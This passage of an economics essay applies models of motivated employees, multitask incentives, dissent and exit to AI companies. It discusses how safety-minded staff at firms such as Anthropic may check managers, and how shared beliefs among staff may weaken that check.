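| Nurse thinks goal harmful, outside option of 0.10 | −0.3 | 0.747 | 0.447 | 0.024 | 0.10 |

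(The numbers break one of the paper's assumptions, that π and θ add up to less than 1. Its purpose is to keep effort below the maximum, and effort here never exceeds 0.6, so the formulas still hold.)

If the clinic leaves the bonus unchanged, the nurse's effort and the clinic's payoff both fall by two-thirds. The nurse still works a little for the money, but her own payoff almost disappears. The clinic can do better by doubling the bonus to 0.4, but it then pays twice as much per success for two-thirds of the original effort, and its payoff is less than half what it was before the change.

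Both of these rows apply only if the nurse has no better job available. If another job is worth 0.10 to her, she would leave at either bonus, since she gets only 0.02 or 0.08. To keep her, the clinic must raise the bonus until e²/2 equals 0.10, which happens when her effort, e, is about 0.447. Because she no longer gets anything from the mission, her effort equals the bonus, so the bonus must also be about 0.447.

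The clinic's payoff falls only slightly, from 0.160 to about 0.158, because the larger bonus also makes the nurse work harder, which recovers most of its cost. So in this example, her ability to leave reduces the clinic's payoff far less than the loss of her motivation, which had already reduced it by 0.20.

### An employee who thinks the new goal is harmful

In the 2005 model θ is never negative, so the worst an employee can feel about a project is indifference. People who joined to prevent some harm may well feel worse if their employer begins to cause it. *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2023) models a workforce over time and allows for a mild version of this, in which motivated staff who put in effort at a firm that has dropped its mission suffer a loss, which can be very small. The extension here makes that loss large.

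Suppose the clinic now sells insured patients treatments they do not need, and the nurse values a success at −0.3 because it troubles her conscience. The old bonus of 0.2 is too small to offset this, so she would rather the programme failed and makes no effort.

If she has an outside option of 0.10, the clinic must offer a bonus of about 0.747 to keep her, and 0.3 of that only makes up for her dislike of the work. The clinic keeps about 0.053 from each success and can expect about 0.024 overall. It would get zero if it let her go and left the post empty, so keeping her is only slightly better.

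The nurse would leave if her outside option were slightly better. The clinic can offer her at most the whole of π without losing money, which would give her (π + θ)²/2, or 0.125. If another job is worth more than that to her, no bonus the clinic can afford will keep her. The limit for the indifferent nurse is 0.32. A modest rise in what rivals pay could therefore cause an organisation to lose the people who object most strongly to its new goal while keeping everyone else.

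The two nurses who stay for an outside option of 0.10 work equally hard, although one is indifferent to the goal and the other thinks it is harmful. Ghatak (2026) points out in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a set of lectures that restates the model, that effort depends only on outside options once those options fix what an employee must receive. The two nurses would differ in what they cost to employ, but a manager who looked only at results would not learn which one objected.

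### What decides between lower effort, higher pay and departure

When a mission changes, the model predicts that staff who cared about the old one will work less, cost more or leave, and that the employer will look for new staff who like the new goal. Three conditions determine which of these happens, and they can change much faster than people's values.

How employees respond to a changed mission depends on their prospects elsewhere. Those with poor prospects stay and work less, while those with good ones get a pay rise or leave. Besley and Ghatak use this to interpret British public services under Margaret Thatcher, whose government tried to change what those services were for. In their account, motivation fell, but unemployment was high, so the government did not have to change how it paid people. When jobs became plentiful and private pay rose in the 1990s, public employers began to consider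 private-style incentives. Besley and Ghatak offer this as an illustration and do not test it, and other things changed in Britain over those years. Still, it suggests that a discontented workforce may look stable until the labour market improves.

How quickly pay adjusts also matters. If the indifferent nurse's outside option is worth 0.05, she would stay at the new bonus, which gives her 0.08, but leave at the old one, which gives her only 0.02. If the clinic takes a year to revise its pay scale, she may leave before it does, although both she and the clinic would have preferred her to stay at the new bonus.

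For the employer, the supply of new recruits may matter more than either. A nurse who values the new goal at 0.4 would restore the clinic's payoff to 0.36, about 0.20 more than it gets from the old nurse after the change. Unless finding and training a replacement costs more than that, the clinic gains by replacing the old nurse, even if she or he would have stayed. Besley and Ghatak therefore expect morale to drop when the mission changes and to recover as new people arrive. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson's advice that reformers should get the organisation to recruit professionals who already share the reformers' values.

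The employer recovers because effort, bonus and profit all return to their earlier levels. Those numbers do not distinguish a clinic that treats the poor from one that sells needless treatments.

Managers can also avoid much of the loss by changing the mission only part of the way. Besley and Ghatak sketch this with a mission that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as how religious a school is. Suppose the clinic's mission runs from 0, where it serves only the poor, to 1, where it serves only the insured. The nurse's ideal is 0 and the clinic's is 1, and the value each places on success falls by half the square of the distance from their ideal. If the clinic moves all the way to 1, success is worth 0.8 to it and nothing to her. If it moves halfway, success is worth 0.675 to the clinic and 0.375 to her. The clinic's best bonus then falls from 0.4 to 0.15, effort rises from 0.4 to about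 0.53, and the clinic's payoff rises from 0.16 to about 0.28. The nurse gets about 0.14, so she would no longer leave for an outside option worth 0.10.

The compromise works only if the nurse can rely on it. If the contract cannot specify the mission, the clinic's managers will choose their own ideal after hiring her, whatever they said at the interview. This makes it hard to recruit people who expect the change and demotivates those who don't when it happens. Besley and Ghatak see this danger as a reason to have trustees protect the mission and to appoint a leader who believes in it. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation exist for roughly this purpose, and a motivated recruit has good reason to ask how much change either would prevent.

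### Why a well-matched organisation resists change

An employer that can foresee these losses will take them into account before it changes anything. Under the best bonus its payoff is

(π + θ)²/4 − w

so a change benefits the employer only if it raises the sum of π and θ. The same rule applies when outside options fix the bonus. An employer with staff who care about nothing but money can ignore θ and adopt any change that raises π.

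Suppose a new policy would raise the value of success to the clinic from 0.8 to 0.9 and lower the nurse's θ from 0.4 to 0.2. The sum would fall from 1.2 to 1.1 and the clinic's payoff from 0.36 to about 0.30, so the clinic keeps the old policy. A clinic whose nurses had never cared about the mission would adopt the new one, because its payoff would rise from 0.16 to about 0.20 (assuming outside options are too poor to matter).

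This is how Besley and Ghatak explain the common complaint that public bureaucracies are conservative. Good matching makes an organisation productive but also harder to change, because a reform that passes an ordinary financial test may fail once managers count the loss of motivation. Managers hold back because they expect to get less work for more money, even if staff have no vote or veto and do not complain.

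A change of mission does the same harm when the pressure for it comes from outside. A donor or a government may offer a charity money on condition that it changes its mission. Besley and Ghatak predict that staff will then lose motivation and the organisation will become less productive. They conjecture that organisations living off an endowment will do better than those that depend on such funders. Investors who press a company to relax a costly commitment do it similar harm if its staff joined because of that commitment.

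In Besley and Ghatak's 2023 model, a firm that wants only profit can also have reason to keep its mission. Keeping the mission costs money each year, but dropping it means paying larger bonuses to staff who no longer enjoy the work. The firm keeps the mission only if the share of motivated staff is above a threshold. Above it, Besley and Ghatak write, workers exercise "soft power" over the firm's objective, and an outsider who saw only its spending on the mission would wrongly think that the firm was neglecting its profits.

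The threshold also makes the timing of a leadership change important. New staff in this model arrive without attachment to the mission and learn it from colleagues. They are more likely to adopt whichever attitude leaves people better off at that firm. If a committed founder hands over to a profit-seeking successor while the motivated share of staff is still below the threshold, the successor drops the mission and the motivated staff gradually disappear. If the handover comes later, the successor keeps the mission and the motivated share keeps growing.

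None of these calculations depends on whether the new goal is good. Nurses attached to an outdated treatment have a lower θ for a better one, and their resistance holds it back. The same resistance protects patients if the clinic is considering needless treatments. Patients' interests enter the calculation only so far as the clinic or the nurses care about them. Besley and Persson (2024), in *Organizational dynamics*, reach the related conclusion that a strong workplace culture is a virtue when it lets managers delegate more authority and a vice when it fits the organisation's objectives badly. That standard takes the objectives as given, but if they have become worse, a culture that fits them badly may be a virtue.

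This resistance is a limited safeguard because the staff's influence is only as large as θ, so a change that adds enough to π will go ahead anyway. In the example, any change that cuts θ by 0.2 is worth making if it raises π by more than 0.2. An AI company that stands to gain billions from an early launch may be far above that threshold.

The resistance also depends on staff being hard to replace. If the clinic can find a nurse who values the new policy at 0.4, it can have π = 0.9 and θ = 0.4 together, for a payoff of about 0.42, and its only reason to hold back is the cost of hiring. The protection is therefore strongest where motivated staff have scarce skills and few people who like the new goal want their jobs.

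### Where the assumptions fail

The model has a single output that the employer can measure perfectly. In many mission-driven jobs, nobody can tell for certain whether the work succeeded. Ghatak allows for this by supposing that the employer sees a signal that is correct with probability q. The employee's effort becomes

e = b(2q − 1) + θ

When q is 1, this is the original formula. When q is 0.5, the signal is no better than a coin toss, and the bonus has no effect on effort. Between these values, the bonus has a weaker effect than in the original formula, while the mission's effect is unchanged. If the signal is right three times in four, the indifferent nurse on a bonus of 0.4 exerts an effort of only 0.2.

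So the worked example overstates how far an employer can make up for a lost mission with money. A bonus restores less of the lost effort when the work is measured less accurately, and none of it when nobody measures the work at all, which is true of much safety work.

The 2005 model also assumes that everybody knows θ, but employers can rarely observe it, and Ghatak still lists how to measure it among the open questions. In the 2023 model, the firm cannot tell who is motivated and offers everyone the same contract.

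Offering everyone the same contract can drive out people whom a better-informed employer would have kept. Suppose the clinic has ten nurses, each with an outside option of 0.10. Five are indifferent to the new goal and five think it harmful, with θ at −0.3. If the clinic knew who objected, it could offer the indifferent nurses a bonus of 0.447 and the objectors 0.747, keep all ten and earn about 0.91 in total. If it doesn't know, it can't offer the larger bonus only to objectors, because every nurse would then claim to object. It would earn about 0.32 by offering all ten 0.747, but about 0.79 by offering 0.447 and losing the five objectors, so it lets them go.

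Ignorance of θ also weakens the resistance to change. A manager who underestimates how much staff care will go ahead with a change that, in the model, should have deterred them, and will discover the mistake only when staff resign. Staff could help themselves by saying what they think beforehand, but the model omits this. The nurse can choose how hard to work and whether to stay, but she cannot argue with a manager, so she has no reason to stay in order to influence a decision.

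The nurse also stops caring about the clinic on the day she leaves. *Impact Trickles Down*, a recent theory of how employees, investors and others respond to a firm's conduct, places the 2005 model among those with "warm-glow" preferences, in which people value their own part in good work rather than its consequences as such. A nurse with these preferences gets −0.3 if she helps to sell needless treatments and 0 if someone else sells them. But many people who join an organisation to prevent harm presumably care about the harm no matter who causes it.

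That difference can reverse the prediction about who leaves. Suppose the nurse who thinks the new goal is harmful still has the old bonus of 0.2, and the clinic would replace her with an enthusiast whose effort is 0.6. If she cares only about her own part, she leaves, because she would get 0.10 elsewhere and 0 at the clinic. If she cares about the patients, leaving still gives her 0.10, but it also brings a 60% chance of an outcome she values at −0.3, for a total of −0.08. She does better to stay and make no effort, which gives her 0.

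In Besley and Ghatak's 2001 work on who should own public projects, as Ghatak describes it, a party that walks away still cares what happens to the project, just as the nurse would. The calculation is only a rough guide to behaviour, because a clinic would soon replace a nurse who did no work. But she would have an even stronger reason to stay if she could also change a manager's mind, or delay the treatments while the clinic looked for her replacement.

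## How motivated staff act as a check on managers, and when like-mindedness weakens it

Safety work is hard to motivate with a bonus because even careless work usually causes no accident. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year if engineers test it carelessly and a 1% chance if they test it well. If the company paid a bonus for every accident-free year, careless engineers would receive it 98% of the time and careful ones 99% of the time. If an engineer would need $10,000 to make up for the extra effort of careful testing, the bonus would have to be $1 million, and the company would pay it to careless engineers almost as often as to careful ones.

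Measures that are easier to count create other problems. If an employer pays for each hazard reported, staff will submit trivial reports, and if it pays for a clean record, they have a reason to keep quiet. Many employers pay for other results, such as products shipped, and hope that staff also do the testing.

### Why a bonus for output draws effort from testing

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why that hope tends to fail. They began with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, writing and speech, which the test did not cover. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina had gone further and given pupils the answers.

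In their model, an employee divides attention between two tasks. The employer can measure one, such as writing new software features, but not the other, such as looking for faults. Both tasks are equally tiring per hour. Employees do not mind working up to some limit and need a financial incentive only to go beyond it. The work is worth nothing if the employee completely neglects the unmeasured task.

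If the employer pays any bonus for features but none for looking for faults, the employee spends all their time on features, and the work becomes worthless. If the employer pays a fixed wage, the employee works up to the limit and does not mind how the hours are divided, so they follow instructions. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the employer can measure features well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for this in ordinary contracts. Homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and that would cancel a deadline clause. They also cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales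 staff instead of independent agents where it was hard to measure what each person had sold.

An employee who values testing will keep doing some of it even when other work earns a bonus. Suppose an engineer values testing because it might prevent harm. After t hours of testing in a week, one more hour is worth 60 − 3t dollars to the engineer, while an hour spent on features earns a bonus of α dollars. The engineer keeps testing until 60 − 3t falls to α. The table compares this engineer with one who values each hour of testing half as much and one who doesn't value it at all.

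| Bonus per hour on features | Committed engineer | Half as committed | Indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 20 hours of testing | 20 hours | As instructed |
| $15 | 15 hours | 10 hours | None |
| $30 | 10 hours | None | None |
| $60 | None | None | None |

With no bonus, the first two engineers test for the same number of hours, so a manager would see no sign that one of them cares less. Their testing hours differ only when the company pays a bonus for features. So a company that rewards output heavily may lose much of its testing when staff become less committed, even if it hasn't changed anyone's pay.

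Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured work to one person, who can earn a bonus, and the work that is hard to measure to another, who earns a fixed wage. Many companies have a separate safety team for similar reasons. But the model assumes that the employer wants faults found. If managers would rather launch, an indifferent tester on a fixed wage will test as little as the managers want. A tester who values the work will keep looking and may find faults the managers did not want to hear about.

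### How the threat of less effort restrains a chief executive

Staff can also restrain managers without voicing objections. Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2011) argue in *The Internal Governance of Firms* that chief executives have reason not to plunder a company, even when its shareholders are weak and its board is obliging, because they need the effort of subordinates who care about its future.

Suppose a chief executive will retire at the end of the year, cares only about money and can take home whatever cash the company does not invest. A junior manager will take over next year. She gets nothing from this year's profits, so her only reason to work hard is to learn how to run the company. The chief executive first commits to leaving a certain amount in the company, which she can check in the accounts. She then decides how hard to work, the company earns its cash for the year, and the chief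 executive takes the rest.

To put numbers on this, let k be the amount the chief executive leaves and s the junior manager's effort, both in millions of dollars. Suppose the company will be worth 2√(ks) to her and her effort costs her s. She does best by setting s equal to k. If this year's cash is 4√s, the chief executive faces these choices:

| Left for the future | Manager's effort | This year's cash | Chief executive takes |
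| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

If the chief executive leaves nothing, the junior manager has no reason to work, and the chief executive gets nothing. The chief executive does best by leaving $4 million, despite having no interest in what happens to it.

The restraint depends on several conditions. What the chief executive leaves behind must make the manager's effort more valuable to her, as it does here. Both of them must also contribute to the company's earnings. A chief executive who could run the company alone would have no reason to keep the manager motivated. If the manager already did nearly all the work, what she had learned would hardly matter in the top job, so she would gain little from getting it. Finally, she must have something to lose by leaving. Acharya and colleagues note that the mechanism fails when employees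 are interchangeable between companies.

Large American companies seem to meet the last condition, at least near the top. In the data that Acharya and colleagues examined, nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the company's four highest-ranking executives below the chief executive the year before. This supports the assumption that subordinates have a stake in the future, but it does not show that anyone worked less because a chief executive was taking too much.

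Each subordinate works less when there is less to work for, and a chief executive who expects this behaves better in advance. In Hirschman's terms, this check is neither exit nor voice. Subordinates do not argue, which Acharya and colleagues call "probably an easy way to get fired," and they do not need to organise.

### From company finances to safety

Safety-minded staff could restrain the head of an AI company in the same way. Suppose the chief executive wants to release models quickly and is not worried about the danger, but the company's best researchers are worried. They will put their full effort into a more powerful model only if they believe the company will handle it safely, and they can see how much time, money and computing power go to safeguards. If they see too little, they work less hard and the next model arrives late. To avoid that delay, the chief executive gives safeguards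 enough resources to satisfy the researchers.

This version works only if the chief executive needs the work of the people who care about safety. A safety tester who slows down does not necessarily delay a release, and one who stops looking for faults may speed it up. Researchers who train the models have much more influence, because the company has nothing to release without their work. If only the safety team cared about safety, the chief executive would face little restraint of this kind.

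Whether staff restrain a manager also depends on what they have at stake. The junior manager wants to inherit a valuable company, so she has reason to restrain a boss who wastes its money, but not one who puts strangers at risk, unless the company would pay for the damage. Employees who hold shares are in much the same position. To restrain a boss who endangers strangers, staff have to care about those strangers, and hiring for a mission is supposed to supply that motive.

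Staff also need to know what managers are doing, and Anthropic's promise to show most employees its unredacted risk reports helps with this. But leading AI researchers can move easily between companies, so they have less stake in the state in which managers leave any one company. Their threat to leave may restrain managers more than their threat to slow down.

### When disagreement makes a manager follow the evidence

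Staff may differ from their boss in which decision they want, as well as in how much they care. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) analyses when this difference is useful. In its model of a two-person organisation, a *decision maker* has information about which project is best and chooses one, and an *implementer*, who may not have that information, carries it out. Each has a favourite project. Dissent here means a difference between these preferences, whether or not anybody voices it.

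A simplified example shows how dissent can help. A manager must either release an AI model now or rework it first, and the two plans are equally likely to be right. A plan succeeds only if it is right and an engineer carries it out well. The manager sees test results that point to the right plan seven times in ten. The engineer sees only the manager's decision.

The manager prefers releasing, and values a successful release at 3 and a successful rework at 1. The engineer's effort equals the value they place on the plan's success multiplied by their estimate of the chance that the plan is right. An engineer who shares the manager's preference values a successful release at 0.9 and a successful rework at 0.3, and one with the opposite preference reverses those values.

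| | Engineer prefers release | Engineer prefers rework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision when tests favour release | Release | Release |
| Decision when tests favour rework | Release | Rework |
| Effort on a release | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Effort on a rework | – | 0.63 |
| Overall chance of success | 22.5% | 29.4% |

With a like-minded engineer, the manager releases the model whatever the tests show. Even when the test results favour rework and a release has only a 30% chance of being right, the manager expects 3 × 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.41, from releasing, and at most 0.15 from a rework that the engineer has little enthusiasm for.

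With the other engineer, the manager does worse by ignoring the tests. When the tests favour rework, the manager can expect about 0.19 from a release and 0.44 from a rework, because the engineer will work three times as hard on the rework. When they favour release, the figures are reversed and the manager releases. The manager now follows the test results, despite having the same preferences as before and hearing no objection.

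Dissent also makes the manager's decisions more believable. The engineer who prefers rework puts an effort of 0.21 into a release because they know that this manager releases only when the tests support it. If the manager released every time, the engineer would learn nothing from the decision and would put in only 0.15.

The like-minded engineer puts more than twice as much effort into a release as the dissenting one, and whether dissent improves decisions enough to make up for that depends on how accurate the tests are. If they were right only 55% of the time, the chance of success with the dissenting engineer would fall to about 18%, below the 22.5% with a like-minded one. The like-minded engineer is also the better choice when the right decision is fairly obvious. If releasing were the right plan nine times in ten, a single unfavourable result from these tests would not change the best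 decision, and the chance of success would be about 73% with the like-minded engineer and 24% with the dissenting one.

Dissent is therefore most useful when the right decision is uncertain and the available evidence is good enough to improve it. The right decision about releasing a powerful AI system is clearly uncertain. It is less clear that the evidence is good enough, given the limits Anthropic has admitted in its own tests. Poor tests weaken the case for dissent in this model, but they are also a reason to build better tests.

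### Reviewers who distrust the people they review

An organisation may want some employees whose sympathies differ from its own. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) argues this for officials such as police officers, tax inspectors and social workers, who decide what happens to a member of the public, the *client*. The officials' pay hardly depends on how well they decide, so they investigate a case carefully only if they care about the outcome.

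Whether staff should sympathise with their clients depends on what the clients want. A heart patient wants surgery only if it is needed, so a doctor who cares about patients has a reason to diagnose carefully. But someone who has cheated on their taxes wants the inspector to miss it, so Prendergast concludes that the government should hire inspectors who are somewhat hostile to taxpayers, because sympathetic ones would have less reason to look closely.

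Complaints strengthen the argument for hostility. Shoppers who receive too little change tell the cashier, while those who receive too much may keep it, so a cashier's random mistakes leave shoppers with more money overall.

The teams that want to release their models are similar clients for a safety reviewer at an AI company. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 models, of which 50 are safe. A careless reviewer fails 20 safe models and passes 20 unsafe ones, while a careful reviewer makes 5 of each mistake. Both pass 50 models at first. Teams whose safe models failed then appeal, and senior managers correct those mistakes, but no team appeals against a mistaken approval. After the appeals, the careless reviewer has approved 70 models and the careful one 55.

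Release teams are thus better off with the careless reviewer, but the public is worse off, because 20 unsafe models get through instead of 5. A reviewer who sympathises with the release teams has little reason to improve, but one who cares mainly about the people a model might harm has good reason to be careful. Hiring for a safety mission can supply such careful reviewers, provided they do not also believe the mission depends on the company releasing its models first.

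An employer also cannot count on the right people applying. Prendergast finds that if applicants' preferences vary enough, these jobs attract the people who suit the employer best and those who suit it worst, but not those in between. A review team might then attract some applicants who badly want to stop dangerous releases and others who badly want to help releases get approved, and interviewers could not easily tell them apart.

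### Sharing an aim and sharing a theory

Two people can want the same outcome but disagree about how to reach it. Economists usually separate such differences in belief from differences in preference, as Van den Steen (2010) does in *Culture Clash*, a theory of what happens when companies with different cultures merge. In this theory, people who share beliefs delegate more to each other, monitor each other less, work harder and coordinate faster, but they also experiment less and collect less information.

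Suppose a manager and an engineer both think there is a 90% chance that a model is safe. A further test would take two weeks, and both expect it to confirm their view, so they skip it. If the engineer instead puts the chance at 40%, their disagreement may lead both to want the test. The engineer expects it to reveal a fault and persuade the manager, while the manager expects it to reassure the engineer, who will then work on the release more willingly.

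The same theory explains why companies like to hire people who agree with them. A manager who delegates a decision to someone with the same beliefs expects that person to make what the manager considers the right choice. Staff can then decide quickly and with little supervision, which is especially valuable to a company competing to be first.

A mission-driven employer may end up with staff who agree with its strategy even if it doesn't screen for agreement. Suppose 1,000 researchers all want to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. One hundred think the best way is for a careful company to build the most powerful models first, and the other 900 think doing so makes a catastrophe more likely. If a company with this strategy advertises for people who care about safety, most of the 900 will not apply. The people it hires will be sincere and diligent, and nearly all of them will agree with its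 strategy.

Agreement among the staff is weak evidence that the strategy is right, because the company would have hired an equally united staff if the strategy were wrong. It may seem stronger to employees, who have all thought hard about the danger and see able colleagues reach the same conclusion.

This kind of agreement also undermines the restraint that Acharya and colleagues describe, in which researchers work less when they think managers are damaging the future they care about. If managers can present a weaker safeguard as necessary for staying ahead, and staff believe that staying ahead keeps the world safe, staff have no reason to work less and may even work harder. Mission hiring has then brought in people who test carefully and care about the outcome, but who do not resist the decisions that follow from their leaders' theory.

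### Anthropic and the belief in staying ahead

Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 have described something like this. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had also worked at OpenAI, where he thought staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, explains the theory behind the race, which is that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building superhuman AI safely.

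Coxon, who was at the company for only four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about how pressure would affect it later. He also said there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

Shaya Zarkesh, who stayed longer, gives a fuller account. Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because of doubts that the company's existence was making the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and does not accuse the former colleagues of cynicism.

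According to Zarkesh, the problem starts with that altruism. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let the company fall behind.

Zarkesh thinks this reasoning helps explain how the strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more powerful. It then planned to stay near the front of the field without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The letter also cites the removal of the pause commitment. On this account, the aim stayed the same, and each step followed from a belief about how to serve it.

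The letter also explains why the belief is hard to correct from inside. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead, so it has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. A more generous view of OpenAI would weaken its safety argument for racing OpenAI. Employees face a similar problem, because trusting rivals more would mean considering that their own work may be doing harm, which is very uncomfortable for people who see themselves as altruists.

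Van den Steen argues that colleagues who agree collect less information because they expect to learn little from it. The staff Zarkesh describes also have a reason to avoid learning that their rivals are more careful than they thought. Zarkesh writes that biases are particularly hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them, and admits recognising the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Yet Zarkesh had noticed some of it while still working there, and described the company's culture as a kind of hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

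The letter is one person's testimony, so it is better evidence of Zarkesh's own thinking than of what thousands of colleagues think. Zarkesh formed some of these views during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists, who may share assumptions of their own. Distrust of a competitor can also be justified, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI from having worked there.

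Zarkesh also mentions that few people leave Anthropic. This could be because the company is serving its mission well, or because nearly everyone who doubted its strategy never applied.

### The case for a staff that trusts its leaders

Anthropic's leaders see the same unity as a strength. Amodei spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (2026). Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour about its strategy, the industry and world politics, working from a three- or four-page document. He takes questions and answers more in writing during the week.

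Amodei argues that a chief executive who has hired people he trusts can admit problems and be "entirely unfiltered," while one who doubts the staff's motives has to speak defensively, as companies do in public. Employees who hear about problems early can help to solve them, or object before a decision is final. Van den Steen's theory gives Amodei's argument some support, because it predicts that people with shared beliefs communicate more.

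Staff seem able to speak frankly about the danger. When Coxon resigned, two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned. People who feared for their jobs would probably not write this under their own names.

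But people can be frank about the danger and still agree completely about what to do. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that rivals would handle it worse, has an even stronger reason to want Anthropic ahead. Amodei's meetings could expose a flaw in that reasoning, but only if someone there doubts it and expects a fair hearing. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's approach with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, whose critics say that unrestrained openness can make employees more guarded.

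A decision that reduced Anthropic's lead would be better evidence. Zarkesh credits the company with several, including delaying the training of its next large model and moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. These decisions suggest that the company's beliefs allow it to sacrifice some speed. It is less clear that debate among staff led to them, since leaders who share the staff's concern about safety might have made them anyway. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

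A company may be able to keep much of the benefit of a united staff by choosing carefully where to place people who disagree. In Landier and colleagues' theory, dissent harms a project because the dissenter has to carry it out. Reviewers do not build the model, so their doubts about the strategy do less harm, and by Prendergast's argument those doubts may make them better reviewers. Anthropic has recently embedded outside evaluators, according to Zarkesh's letter, and they did not have to believe in its strategy to want the work.

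## Who leaves when the mission changes

The economist Albert Hirschman, who named "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining), noticed that exit can weaken voice. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how Nigeria's state railway went on serving its customers badly even though lorries competed for its freight. The customers who minded delays most, and who would have complained hardest, switched to lorries. Public money covered the lost revenue, so their departure did the railway's managers little harm. The remaining customers put up with the service.

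When an organisation changes its mission, the employees who care most about the old one may leave first. If they do, managers lose the people who were most likely to object.

### Why the most committed may leave first

The order in which people leave depends on where else they can work. Anna, Ben and Carl, the engineers from the earlier example, value the mission at $60,000, $25,000 and nothing a year, and each could earn $200,000 at an ordinary company. Suppose their employer pays $210,000 and then changes its goals, which halves the mission's value to Anna and Ben. A rival that still pursues the old mission pays $185,000. The table shows the salary plus the value of the mission for each engineer.

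| | Employer before the change | Employer after the change | Rival with the old mission | Ordinary company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | $270,000 | $240,000 | $245,000 | $200,000 |
| Ben | $235,000 | $222,500 | $210,000 | $200,000 |
| Carl | $210,000 | $210,000 | $185,000 | $200,000 |

Only Anna leaves, taking a $25,000 pay cut. If the rival did not exist, she would stay, because half of the mission and a good salary are still better than an ordinary job.

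Employees leave in a different order when pay is lower and there is no rival. Suppose the employer pays $180,000, so Carl never joined. After the change, the job is worth $192,500 to Ben, who leaves for the ordinary company, and $210,000 to Anna, who stays. Anna was the most committed, so the job could lose more of its value to her before she would consider leaving.

Hirschman's prediction depends on the people who care most having an alternative that suits them. Anthropic has been one for OpenAI's safety researchers since 2021. Anthropic's staff have no obvious equivalent if they come to think the company has lost sight of its mission, unless they are willing to give up working at a leading AI company.

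### When a threat is stronger than a departure

An employee loses most of her influence when she resigns. Suppose a company would earn an extra $10 million by skipping a safety review, and losing a researcher who objects would cost it $15 million in delays. If managers are sure that she will resign over the review, they will keep the review. If she resigns without warning, the company loses the $15 million whether or not it keeps the review, so it would earn $10 million more by skipping it.

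With these numbers, managers will give way to her threat to leave only if they think she is more than two-thirds likely to carry it out. If she does leave, her colleagues may still benefit, since managers will probably take the next threat more seriously.

Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean an attachment that keeps people in an organisation longer than they would otherwise stay, in the hope that it will improve. This gives them time to object. Loyalty is most useful where leaving is easy, as it is for leading AI researchers, because without it people would leave at the first disappointment. But managers can ignore employees who would never leave, so the employees with the most influence are those who are reluctant to leave but would if things got bad enough.

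AI companies have reason to take such threats seriously. Anthropic's IPO filing lists dependence on key staff as a business risk, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman, the chief executive, to Microsoft after the board dismissed him. The board reinstated him within days, and hardly anyone had to leave. Three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Threats to leave can therefore remove a check on a chief executive, even though they can also protect a safety review.

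### Federal officials after a change of president

A new American president can change a government agency's goals while its career staff keep their jobs, so changes of president provide a regular test of who leaves. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied this in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, using the personnel records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. The researchers used expert ratings of each agency's mission as liberal, conservative or neither, and counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat.

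They found the clearest response among the roughly 7,000 career officials in the Senior Executive Service, who work directly under the president's appointees. In an ordinary year 7.7% of them left, compared with 9.3% in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. The mismatch effect was strongest in the first three years of a presidency, so in a 2019 revision of the paper the researchers added up the departures they expected over that period.

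| Situation of the senior officials | Estimated share leaving within three years |
| --- | --- |
| No new president, no mismatch, high priority for the president | 19.8% |
| The same, but with a new president | 21.2% |
| Also in a mismatched agency | 24.0% |
| Also a low priority for the president | 25.9% |

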